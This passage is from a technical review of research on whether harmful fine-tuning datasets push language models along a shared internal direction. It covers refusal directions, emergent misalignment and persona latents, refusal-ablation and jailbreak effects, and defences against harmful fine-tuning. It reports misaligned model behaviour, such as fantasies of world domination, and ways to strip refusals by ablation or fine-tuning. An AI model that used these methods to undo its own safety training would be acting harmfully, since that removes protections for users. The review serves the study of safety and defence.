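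The detector therefore has to be tested on new prompts. It counts a prompt as unsafe if the prompt's cosine similarity with the reference, averaged over the retained slices, is above 0.25. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them in form. The detector caught 190 of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged about 32 of the safe ones. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user requests, it caught two thirds of the unsafe prompts, and a quarter of the prompts it flagged were safe.

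The choice of reference prompts made little difference. Xie and colleagues wrote ten unsafe prompts, including requests to advertise drugs, build a bomb, praise the health benefits of smoking and predict a bank's collapse. They repeatedly drew two at random as references and measured the area under the precision-recall curve on XSTest, where 1 is perfect and random guessing would score about 0.44. The average was 0.91, compared with 0.93 when they used all ten. Two prompts could not have worked nearly as well as ten if each subject had its own gradient direction, so this result is the clearest sign that unsafe requests from different domains produce similar gradients.

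The similarity is stronger in some parts of the model than in others. When Xie and colleagues used the full gradient instead of the selected slices, the score on ToxicChat fell from 0.76 to 0.63. When they fitted a weight for each slice on ToxicChat's own training data, the score rose to 0.82, which suggests that the most useful slices vary somewhat between datasets.

Changing the answer or the model shows where the similarity comes from. The table gives scores on XSTest.

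| Model | Answer paired with the request | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained | "Sure" | 0.936 |
| Safety-trained | "I'm Sorry" | 0.914 |
| Safety-trained | "I" | 0.687 |
| Base | "Sure" | 0.574 |

Without safety training, the detector does little better than guessing, so the common direction comes from safety training rather than from harmful text itself. Safety training probably gives the model a single mechanism for deciding whether to refuse, and any answer that commits the model to complying or refusing engages it. The result for "I'm Sorry" fits this explanation well. It also means that the gradients can be similar when the model expects to give the answer and the loss is therefore low.

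All of this is compatible with the refusal explanation. Xie and colleagues paired each request with a one-word answer, whereas a real harmful training example may have a 200-word answer, with most of its gradient coming from later tokens. They tested only one family of models and no harmful answers to ordinary requests. *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models* (2025) also questions the use of cosine similarity, which it says has a "directional bias", and proposes comparing gradients without their signs. The gradients (3, 4) and (3, −4) have a cosine similarity of −0.28, but without their signs they are identical. A match without signs would therefore show that unsafe prompts affect the same weights, but not that they push those weights in the same direction.

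### The refusal direction in activations

The best-known evidence of a common mechanism comes from activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. They gave each model a small set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, and subtracted the average activations of the second set from those of the first:

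$$r=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}a(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}a(x)$$

Here H is the set of harmful instructions, B is the harmless set and a(x) is the list of activations at a chosen layer and token. The subtraction cancels whatever the sets have in common. If the averages were (5, 2) and (1, 2), the difference would be (4, 0). The second number, which might reflect that every text is an instruction in English, drops out.

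In each model, removing this one direction from the activations suppressed refusals of harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. This causal evidence is important because a difference between averages always exists, so finding one would prove little by itself. The same direction worked across harmful instructions on many subjects, so the models don't have a separate refusal mechanism for each.

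If refusals of every kind depend on one direction, any harmful examples that teach a model not to refuse could weaken its use of that direction, whatever their subject. Arditi and colleagues compared requests in fixed models, so they didn't test the direction claim, which is about how training changes a model.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. The directions for refusals based on safety or content policy were closer to one another than to those for refusals made because the model lacked an ability or the request was unclear. But steering the model along any of these directions gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. An analysis of the model's internal features suggests this is because the categories share a core of features,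 and each adds others that mostly affect the style of the refusal. Domains of harm could therefore have different directions and still depend on a shared component.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found many directions that can control refusal, which together form cones. A cone contains every positive mixture of its edges, so a cone with edges (1, 0) and (0, 1) also contains (2, 1). The edges can be at right angles, so two directions may both control refusal without resembling each other. Cones of low dimension would fit the weaker claim that harmful data share a small set of directions rather than a single one.

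Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness, at the tokens of the instruction, and for refusal, at the tokens just after it. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. The harmfulness direction is more promising for the shared-harm view because it could in principle respond to harmful content in a text the model would never refuse.

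### Emergent misalignment

All the evidence so far involves requests that a safety-trained model would refuse, so it can't separate what the requests share because they are harmful from what they share because the model would refuse them. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of harmful data makes a model broadly harmful, can separate the two. In the standard example, from Betley and colleagues (2025), the training data contain only insecure computer code. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* describes how the resulting model sometimes fantasises about world domination or chooses Hitler as its ideal dinner guest.

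These training examples don't contradict any refusals, and they don't share a subject with the questions that reveal the change. If training on them still makes the model worse at everything, the training must have strengthened something general.

The leading account of what that is comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study of GPT-4o by researchers at OpenAI. It concerns activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

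$$a(x)\approx b+\sum_k f_k(x)\,d_k$$

Each direction d_k is called a latent, and f_k(x) is how active it is on text x. For any one text, nearly all the f_k are zero, so we can often tell what a latent responds to. Subtracting averages, as Arditi and colleagues did, gives one direction that may mix several things, which a sparse autoencoder can separate.

The researchers identified latents that changed during fine-tuning, then tested which of them affected the model's behaviour. Latent 10 was the most effective at pushing the original model toward misalignment. In the model's initial training data, quotations from morally questionable characters activated it most. Among jailbreak prompts, those with instructions to play a different character activated it most. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" latent because it seems to represent a kind of character rather than any one harmful trait.

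*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also reports that the latent can predict whether a fine-tuned model will be misaligned, and that training a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples makes it aligned again. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) explains that a model learns many kinds of character from its training text, and that training it on wrong answers in one area can bring out a careless or misleading one.

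The latent exists before any harmful fine-tuning, which strongly supports the view. It would be surprising if training on different harmful datasets created the same direction from nothing, but if the direction is already there, training only has to strengthen it. The persona account also explains why the change is broad, because someone who knowingly writes insecure code may well give bad advice about other things.

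Still, a single latent is only part of the explanation. The study found several misaligned persona features, and the toxic one had the strongest effect. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds another group of latents, several related to answering questions or giving advice. Strengthening these helped realign a misaligned model, but steering them did little to make a model misaligned, whereas steering persona latents could do both. Harmful fine-tuning may therefore strengthen one set of features while weakening another, and two datasets could do this in different proportions.

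Soligo and colleagues (2025) proposed that different misaligned models share a direction, which *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) calls a "convergent misalignment direction". This is a popular explanation of emergent misalignment. The natural test is to extract the direction from a model trained on one harmful dataset, remove it from the activations of a model trained on another, and count how many misaligned answers remain. This test is close to ideal because it checks both that the domains share a direction and that the direction affects the model's answers. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* disputes how well the direction carries over between datasets, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment.

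Two further results from 2025 favour the shared view. Runjin Chen and colleagues studied persona vectors, which are directions in activations that correspond to character traits, and found that they transfer between different datasets that cause misalignment. Casademunt and colleagues identified directions linked to misalignment and removed them from the activations during training. This cut emergent misalignment tenfold, and the model still learned the task. The result goes further than steering a finished model, because it shows that the harmful training produced its broad effects through those directions.

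### Why different datasets might converge

An explanation of the shared direction also has to account for why training produces it, since a model trained on insecure code could fit the data equally well by learning only to write insecure code. The most natural answer is that a general change lowers the loss faster than a narrow one.

A toy model with a few weights shows how this could happen. Suppose the strength of harmful behaviour on topic k is

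$$h_k=c\,a+b_k$$

where a is a weight that affects every topic, b_k affects only topic k, and c is how strongly the shared weight acts. All the weights start at zero. The training data cover only topic A and have the squared loss (h_A − 1)², so they push h_A toward 1.

With c = 3, a purely narrow solution needs b_A = 1, and a purely general one needs only a = 0.33. Gradient descent changes both weights in proportion to how much each affects the result, ending at a = 0.3 and b_A = 0.1. Harmful behaviour on a topic absent from the data rises to 0.9. Training on topic B instead would change a and b_B by the same amounts. The last column of the table compares the two updates.

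| c | Change in the shared weight | Change in the topic's own weight | Harmful behaviour on other topics | Cosine similarity of updates for two topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In this model, the spread of harm to other topics and the similarity of the updates both equal c²/(c² + 1). The initial loss is 1 in every row, so it carries no information about c.

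In the toy model, confining the harm to topic A takes a larger change than letting it spread. If the data include harmless answers on topic B, training has to reach h_A = 1 while holding h_B at 0. With c = 3, the smallest change that does this is 2.3 times as long as the smallest one that lets the harm spread. Training on purely harmful data does not push the model toward this narrow solution.

Real models have billions of weights and are not linear, so whether they behave like this depends on whether they contain something like the shared weight, with a large enough effect. The toxic persona latent is the best candidate so far. The same argument applies to harmless traits such as politeness or brevity, which is another reason to compare harmful datasets with harmless ones before concluding that the direction is about harm. The value of c may also differ between datasets. For example, bad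 medical advice might draw heavily on a shared tendency to mislead people, and insecure code only slightly. The direction a model learns would then depend on its training data.

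## The view that the direction depends on the training data

On this view, different harmful datasets make a model broadly harmful along different directions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* presents the main case for this view. In it, Li, Dai and colleagues tested the convergent direction on more varied training data. Some other researchers have found several directions for refusal, and others have found no direction specific to safety. Some of these findings contradict the idea of a shared direction, while others only limit the kinds of data it covers.

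### Comparing directions across datasets

The evidence that emergently misaligned models converge on one direction came mostly from datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Li and colleagues point out that these datasets share a format, in which a user asks for advice and the assistant gives it. They added insecure code and a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and they also rewrote the medical and aesthetic datasets as code. They extracted directions from 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo and Qwen by the usual method, which subtracts a misaligned model's average activations on its aligned answers from those on its misaligned answers.

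| Model | Datasets compared | Mean cosine similarity | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
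| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The direction seems to depend more on the format of the training data than on its subject. Training on dangerous medical advice and on a taste for bad music gave nearly the same direction, while the same medical advice written as code gave a rather different one. The table therefore supports convergence across subjects within a format, but contradicts it across formats. It is also unclear whether the common direction represents harmfulness, since a taste for bad music is harmless.

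Some of the low values could come from measurement error. If two estimates each have a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the same true direction, and their errors are unrelated, their similarity with each other will be only about 0.49. Models trained on code also give fewer misaligned answers, which leaves fewer to average over. So the 0.46 may understate the true similarity. The −0.04 is harder to explain by error, because if there were a strong shared direction, at least one estimate would have to be almost entirely noise to produce a value that low.

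Li and colleagues then tested whether the insecure-code direction affects a model trained on medical advice. They removed it from the activations by ablation, which subtracts the component of an activation vector a along a direction r̂ of length 1:

$$a' = a-(a\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$$

Ablating one direction removes a share of another direction's squared length equal to the square of their cosine similarity. Ablating the financial direction would remove 59% of the medical direction's squared length. Ablating the insecure-code direction would remove only 0.16%, so we might expect it to leave the medical model about as misaligned as before.

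| Direction removed from the medical-advice model | Misaligned and coherent answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48 |
| Its own | 1.30 |
| The insecure-code model's | 15.28 |

Ablating the insecure-code direction from the medical model more than tripled its rate of misaligned answers. One possible reason is that the model's activations had a negative component along this direction, on its aligned side, and ablation set that component to zero. Another is that the measure counts only coherent answers, so it would also rise if ablation made more of the answers coherent. Ablating a few random directions would show how much of the change is specific to this one. Whatever the cause, the result contradicts the claim that one direction accounts for emergent misalignment regardless of the training data.

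### Format and distance

Li and colleagues compared models trained on the same content in two formats. For example, they turned a false rule about who may donate blood into a function that takes a person's exercise routine and supplements as inputs. They also rewrote insecure code as conversations in which a user asks for programming advice. Changing the format alone cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. They argue that training on advice has more effect because the test questions look more like requests for advice than like unfinished functions.

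The persona account could explain this differently. A false medical rule in a code function might be a programmer's mistake, whereas the same rule given to a worried patient suggests that its author is willing to mislead people. Rewriting may therefore change what the text implies about its author, even if the factual claims stay the same.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) separates the effect of the training data's domain from that of its task. The researchers fine-tuned an aligned model on misaligned answers from one combination of domain and task, then tested it on others. Misalignment remained substantial in new domains when the task stayed the same, but dropped sharply on new tasks, even in similar domains. Its spread therefore depended more on the task than on the domain, so a direction might work for many domains of harm as long as the attack data have a similar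 form.

Li and colleagues also tried to predict which questions a fine-tuned model would answer harmfully. They took 822 prompts from real conversations, all of which could plausibly receive a harmful answer, and measured how far each lay from the training data in the original model's activations:

$$d(x)=1-\cos\big(a(x),\mu\big),\qquad \mu=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}a\big(x_i^{\text{train}}\big)$$

Here a(x) is the activation vector at the last token of prompt x, and μ is the average of these vectors over the N training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 score its answers for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the mean Spearman correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). The further a prompt was from the training data, the less harmful the answer tended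 to be. Before the harmful fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07.

The figure of −0.73 is for groups of up to 20 prompts with similar distances, and averaging over a group removes much of the variation between individual prompts. Li and colleagues also report the layer with the best correlation in each setting, though they found the pattern at many layers. For the advice datasets, the nearby prompts were also the most open-ended, which gives a model more room to answer harmfully. They found no such relationship for insecure code.

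A correlation with distance limits how broadly a shared direction applies but does not rule one out, because a model could have one misalignment direction that becomes more active the more a prompt resembles the training data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations from before fine-tuning can predict how misaligned a model's answers will be afterwards. Fine-tuning shifted the activations on training prompts and evaluation prompts in moderately to highly similar ways, so some of the change carries over to unrelated questions, as would be expected with a general direction. However, they compared shifts between prompts, and showing that different datasets converge on the same direction would require comparing the shifts from each dataset.

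Li and colleagues think the distance pattern is evidence against a general evil persona. When they used a system prompt to tell four models to be evil, the average correlation was −0.08, compared with −0.75 after training on insecure code. But the individual correlations under the evil prompt ranged from −0.66 to 0.69. The comparison also isn't quite a fair test of the persona account, because a system prompt is present in every conversation, while training might teach a model to adopt a persona mainly in situations that resemble the training data.

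They found a direction that predicts harmful answers, but they had to fit it separately for each model and dataset. When they added random tokens to a question, its predictions of how harmfulness changed had correlations between 0.53 and 0.75, compared with −0.06 to 0.69 for the usual misalignment direction. The fitted direction had an advantage because it was trained on harmfulness scores, so this comparison is weaker evidence about whether the models have a common direction than the cosine similarities are.

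Differences between datasets also appear in behaviour. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight open-weight models, using 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. A single direction with a fixed effect would not produce such differences, so the datasets must also change other things, though they could still share one component.

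### Shared attention heads

The best reply from those who think directions converge is *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026), because it goes beyond comparing directions. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned three copies of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. They then examined the attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another, to find which ones did most to move each copy toward its misalignment direction.

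For each head, they put its fine-tuned output into the original model and measured how much closer the activations moved to the misalignment direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. If each top five were chosen at random from the 368 heads tested, the expected number of heads in all three would be less than 0.001. However, some heads may contribute more than others to any change in a model's behaviour, so harmless fine-tuning would be a better baseline than random choice.

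They also tested whether the heads affect behaviour by replacing the outputs of the top five in each copy with the original model's outputs. The last column gives the average result of replacing random heads from the same layers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers, no change (%) | Top five heads replaced (%) | Random heads replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
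| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme-sports advice | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

Finally, they moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one copy to another. On average, this restored between 59% and 119% of the effect the receiving copy's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. The shared heads are therefore partly interchangeable, which we would not expect if each dataset had created its own mechanism. The experiment used only nine test prompts. Also, the medical model had written all the answers used to find the directions, which may have made the three copies look more alike.

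Haseeb and Tahir agree with Li and colleagues where their data overlap, because all three datasets are in advice format. Their results strengthen the case for convergence within that format but don't show that it extends to insecure code. Repeating the experiment with an insecure-code model would test whether that model relies on the same heads despite its different direction.

Directions with a low cosine similarity can also have a common effect later in the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes such a case from the original work on convergence. Fine-tuning added an update that could change the activations along only one direction, which had a cosine similarity of 0.04 with the misalignment direction. Yet the update could not cause misalignment downstream without the misalignment direction. Dissimilar weight updates therefore don't rule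 out a shared direction in the activations. This argument is weaker against Li and colleagues, who compared the activations themselves at every layer.

### More than one refusal direction

Research on refusal has also moved away from a single direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by gradient descent rather than by subtracting averages. Removing a direction had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it had to make the model refuse harmless requests. They then searched for cones in which every direction met the same conditions.

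Cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions were found in models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Directions from larger cones tended to work less well, especially in small models. The existence of these cones contradicts the idea of a single refusal direction, but a small set of shared directions is still possible, since five dimensions are very few compared with the 5,120 activations per token in Qwen2.5-14B.

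The directions might still act through the same mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction could weaken another in later layers, even when the two were at right angles. So they searched for directions that stay unaffected at every layer when the others are removed, and found several. A small Gemma model answered more harmful requests when more of these directions were removed at once, and removing four or more made it answer more than removing the usual refusal direction did.

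The effects of the removals add up, which is good evidence that the directions affect at least partly separate mechanisms. But a search can find any direction that controls refusal, including some that harmful fine-tuning never changes. Wollschläger and colleagues also acknowledge that they optimised all the directions on the same target answers, which may have limited how distinct the directions could be. Connecting their results to the direction claim would require measuring which of these directions fine-tuning weakens, and whether this varies with the kind of harmful data.

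In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found that directions for different categories of refusal typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, though several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Removing the direction for safety refusals almost eliminated refusals of harmful requests in two of their benchmarks, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond its abilities. The safety direction therefore has a limited range, but it covers several kinds of harm, which is the range relevant to the claim of a common unsafe direction.

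*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) presents evidence of finer divisions within refusal. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to identify features aligned with two category directions. Removing the features for one category mainly reduced refusals in that category, and the two sets mattered at different layers. This contradicts the idea that refusal is a single mechanism with no separate parts, but it is compatible with the common core of features that Joad and colleagues found.

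A model's activations also differ by the kind of harm a request involves. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained a linear classifier to recognise ten harm categories from the activations at the last token of a prompt. Its scores for the categories were between 0.889 and 0.972, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is compatible with a shared direction. Suppose requests about weapons have activations of (3, 1) and requests about fraud have activations of (3, −1). The second number separates them perfectly, yet their cosine similarity is 0.8 because they share a large first number. The classifier already averaged 0.903 at the first layer, so it may have relied largely on the words in the request.

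### Subspaces that are not specific to safety

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) object more broadly that the directions that affect a model's safety also affect its other abilities, so no linear subspace is specific to safety. They tested five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion weights.

They began with the weight changes that turn a base model into an aligned one, and used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the change. They then fine-tuned each aligned model separately on school mathematics and on harmful examples from BeaverTails. The two updates had about the same share of their squared length in the main alignment directions, and that share was no larger than in random subspaces. If the main alignment directions were specific to safety, the harmful update should have had a larger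 share in them than the mathematics update.

The main alignment directions still had a large effect on behaviour. Keeping only the part of the harmful update that lies along them made the model more harmful than keeping a random part of the same size. Doing the same with the mathematics update made the model better at mathematics. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is simply sensitive to change in these directions.

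They also trained models on a mix of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data, then tried to remove the harm from the resulting update. For Qwen2.5-7B, the training raised accuracy from 74% to 81% and harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 5. Across the models, removing the part of the update along the main alignment directions lowered both accuracy and harmfulness. Accuracy fell faster than when they removed random directions, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate. This contradicts the idea that a defender can find harmful changes by looking along the alignment directions. It also makes it more likely that AsFT, the defence that penalises changes at right angles to the alignment direction, works mainly by limiting the size of the update.

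To look for a safety subspace elsewhere, they measured how much the main directions of different updates overlap. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular unit vectors that span two subspaces with k₁ and k₂ dimensions, the overlap is

$$\frac{\lVert Q_1^{\top}Q_2\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)}$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared cosine similarities between the columns. Two planes that meet at right angles along a single line have an overlap of 0.5. In a space of 100 dimensions, two random planes have an expected overlap of 0.02.

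All the overlaps were above chance. In the aligned models, the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most, and each overlapped less with the alignment update. This counts somewhat against the view that harmful training mainly reverses alignment. However, the comparison may favour the mathematics and harmful pair, because both updates started from the same model and came from similar training, whereas alignment had a different starting point and involved a much longer process. Because the harmful data all came from BeaverTails, the result doesn't show whether different harmful datasets change the weights in the same directions.

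A similar test on activations did compare two harmful sources. Ponkshe and colleagues gave the models 5,000 prompts each from BeaverTails, ToxiGen (a dataset of hate speech) and a mathematics benchmark. Activations from the two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with those from mathematics, which contradicts the idea that harmful prompts occupy their own subspace. The mathematics prompts provide a harmless baseline, which much of the work on shared directions lacks.

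A shared direction could exist despite this result, because the method uses the directions in which activations are largest, and a direction can control behaviour without being one of them. Suppose harmful prompts have activations of (10, 1) or (−10, 1), and harmless ones have (10, −1) or (−10, −1). The first number accounts for 99% of the squared length in both groups, so their main directions are identical. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful average gives (0, 2), a direction that separates the groups perfectly. The refusal direction found by Arditi and colleagues could also separate harmful from harmless prompts without being one of the largest. The results are therefore better evidence against defences that filter whole subspaces than against a single direction found by comparing harmful and harmless prompts.

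### Different mechanisms and uneven forgetting

Attacks that use fine-tuning data differently can also affect different internal mechanisms. *No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of fine-tuning data that made Llama-2-7B-Chat about equally harmful. One contained harmful requests with compliant answers, and the other taught the model a new identity and had it begin its answers by introducing itself. Both weakened refusals, but through different components. The first disrupted the signal in the model's upper layers that marks a request as harmful, while the second left that signal largely intact.

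This contradicts the idea that all attacks that undo safety training share a mechanism. It is weaker evidence about different harm domains, because the two datasets differed in attack method. Datasets about weapons and fraud might still work the same way if both simply paired requests with compliant answers. A supporter of convergence could also argue that the two attacks interrupt the same refusal process at different stages.

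The remaining evidence concerns which refusals a model loses. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, aligned a model with 2,000 safe examples and tested it on them repeatedly during harmful fine-tuning. For each example, they counted how often the model gave a harmful answer after starting with a safe one:

$$\text{ForgotNum}_i=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb I\big(\text{HS}_i^t>\text{HS}_i^0\big)$$

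HS is 1 if the answer to example i is harmful at check t and 0 if it is safe. Check t = 0 takes place before fine-tuning. 𝕀 equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They call an example forgotten if its count is above zero.

With 10% or 20% harmful data in an SST2 upload, the model forgot about twice as many examples as with no harmful data. To measure the overlap among three runs, Chen and colleagues divided the number of examples forgotten in all three by the number forgotten in the run with the least forgetting. For example, if three runs forgot 200, 400 and 400 of the 2,000 examples, and 150 were common to all three, the ratio would be 0.75. If the runs forgot examples independently, only about eight would be common to all three. They found substantial overlap across harmful ratios, and across three customer tasks with different samples of harmful data.

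Different uploads may have damaged the same refusals because of the refusals themselves rather than a shared direction, since harmless data damaged many of them too. Chen and colleagues found that the loss on forgotten examples was more sensitive to changes in the weights, which suggests the model had learned them less securely. If so, almost any fine-tuning might damage them first, whatever its direction. All the harmful data also came from BeaverTails, so the experiment can't show whether data from another domain would damage different refusals.

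Their defence uses this pattern. It first simulates an attack, using Alpaca data with 10% harmful examples, to divide the alignment data into vulnerable and invulnerable groups. During alignment, it favours whichever group the model is doing worse on and perturbs the weights to make the safe answers more robust. Across four customer tasks, this lowered the average harmful score from 34.51 to 24.82 without reducing accuracy. On SST2, the score fell from 32.87 to 20.00 with the groups and to 26.42 without them, so the grouping accounts for about half of the improvement.

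Groups found with a Llama model also worked for Qwen2.5-7B, where the defence cut the harmful score from 33.07 to 22.11, so the two models may have similar weak points. This is compatible with a shared direction but limits what that direction could explain. Even if every harmful dataset moved a model along the same line, some refusals would fail much earlier than others.

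## Does a high loss show a shared direction?

In all the competing views, compliant answers to dangerous requests can have high loss under a safety-trained model. The views first differ on whether training on such examples would also change the model in the same way. The size of the loss cannot determine this, because how training on one example affects another depends on their gradients.

### One training step and two examples

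Suppose a model with weights θ takes a training step on example i. If g_i is the gradient of that example's loss and η is the step size, the weights change by −ηg_i. For a small step, the loss of another example j changes by approximately the dot product of its own gradient with that change:

$$\ell_j(\theta-\eta g_i)-\ell_j(\theta)\;\approx\;-\eta\,g_i\cdot g_j\;=\;-\eta\,\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert\,\cos(g_i,g_j)$$

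Training on i therefore lowers the loss of j if the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, raises it if they point in opposite directions, and hardly changes it if they are perpendicular. Neither example's loss appears on the right-hand side.

In a simple case, a model has only two weights, x and y, which both start at zero. The model takes one step of size 0.1 on the first example in the table. The gradient there is (−4, 0), so the step moves the weights to (0.4, 0).

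| Example's loss function | Loss at the start | Gradient at the start | Loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x − 2)² | 4 | (−4, 0) | 2.56 |
| (y − 2)² | 4 | (0, −4) | 4 |
| (x − 3)² | 9 | (−6, 0) | 6.76 |

The first two examples have the same loss, but learning one doesn't help the model learn the other. The first and third have different losses but gradients that point the same way, so learning the first also teaches the model much of the third. The formula predicts 2.4 and 6.6 instead of 2.56 and 6.76 because it leaves out the curvature of the loss, which adds 0.16 to each.

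An example with the loss (x − 0.1)² would start at a loss of only 0.01, but its gradient would have a cosine similarity of 1 with the first example's. A high loss doesn't show that examples share a direction, and examples with a low loss can still share one.

Loss-based weighting requires a high loss but not a shared direction. Suppose an upload consists of the first two examples and a benign one with a loss of 1, all weighted equally. The average loss is 3, so Hu and colleagues' softmax update lowers the weights of the first two by the same amount, even though their gradients are perpendicular.

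A shared direction could even make weighting harder. A training step on one harmful example would also lower the loss on all the others, so the scheduler would treat them as safer. If the gradients were perpendicular, the step would lower only that example's loss.

### Opposition to the alignment data

Loss and direction have a weaker connection through the alignment data. If a harmful example's loss is high because safety training on that data raised it, then by the formula, the example's gradient must on balance have pointed against the alignment gradient during that training.

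But two gradients can both oppose a third without being similar to each other. If the alignment gradient is (−1, −1), the harmful gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine similarity of −0.71 with it and 0 with each other. If two gradients both have a cosine similarity of −c with the alignment gradient, their similarity with each other is at least 2c² − 1. This minimum is 0.62 when c = 0.9 but −0.82 when c = 0.3, so two gradients that only weakly oppose the alignment gradient could point in largely opposite directions.

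Two papers found that gradients from data containing harmful examples opposed the safety gradient. In *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), the cosine similarity between the upload's gradient and the alignment gradient stayed negative throughout training at a harmful ratio of 0.25. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* reports a strong negative correlation for harmful examples in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The correlations for mathematics and code were also mostly negative, although they oscillated around zero. So harmless data can oppose the safety gradient too, and neither measurement compares one harmful domain with another.

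The second of these papers also bases a defence on this opposition. At each step, the defence computes the gradient of a single refusal to the question "How can I bypass safety checks?". If the upload's gradient opposes the refusal gradient, the defence removes the part of the upload's gradient that lies in the refusal gradient's main directions. The table gives the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered.

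| Training data | Before training (%) | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | With the directions removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.5 | 95.5 | 1.9 |
| Mathematics | 1.5 | 7.6 | 0.0 |
| Code | 1.5 | 28.5 | 0.0 |

One refusal was enough to block nearly all the damage from three very different datasets, while mathematics accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of ordinary fine-tuning. This is strong evidence that the damage occurs along a small set of directions. However, two of the datasets are harmless, so the three are more likely to share an effect on refusals than harmful content.

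### What loss curves can show

We can't infer a gradient's direction from the size of the loss. But if training on some examples lowers the loss on others, the formula implies that the two sets' gradients were, on balance, aligned during training.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Booster* that training a model on harmful BeaverTails examples lowered its loss on unseen harmful examples from the same dataset, but training on SST2 did not.

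Harmful examples within BeaverTails therefore seem to have gradients that partly agree. The amount of rehearsal data Booster needs fits this. Its harmful score was 54.0 with 20 harmful examples to rehearse on, but 5.1 with 50, about as good as with 5,000. A sample of 50 could hardly represent the rest so well if every example's gradient pointed in a different direction.

Huang and colleagues attribute the fall in loss on unseen examples to those examples coming from the same distribution as the training examples. The curves thus show that training on some examples from a source lowers the loss on others from that source, which could be due to a common format or style. SST2 is also a weak control, because a model can learn one-word labels without learning anything about paragraphs of prose. Training on harmless answers of the same length might also lower the loss on harmful ones, just by making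 the model better at writing in the same style.

The same experiments give another reason to distinguish the size of the loss from how it changes during training. When 10% of the uploaded data was harmful, the model aligned with Booster started with a lower loss on the harmful examples than the conventionally aligned model, but its loss fell more slowly. After 2,000 steps, the conventionally aligned model had a lower loss and a much higher harmful score. A provider who aligned a model with Booster and then weighted examples by loss might have a weaker signal, even though the model resists harmful training better.

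### Damage that crosses domains

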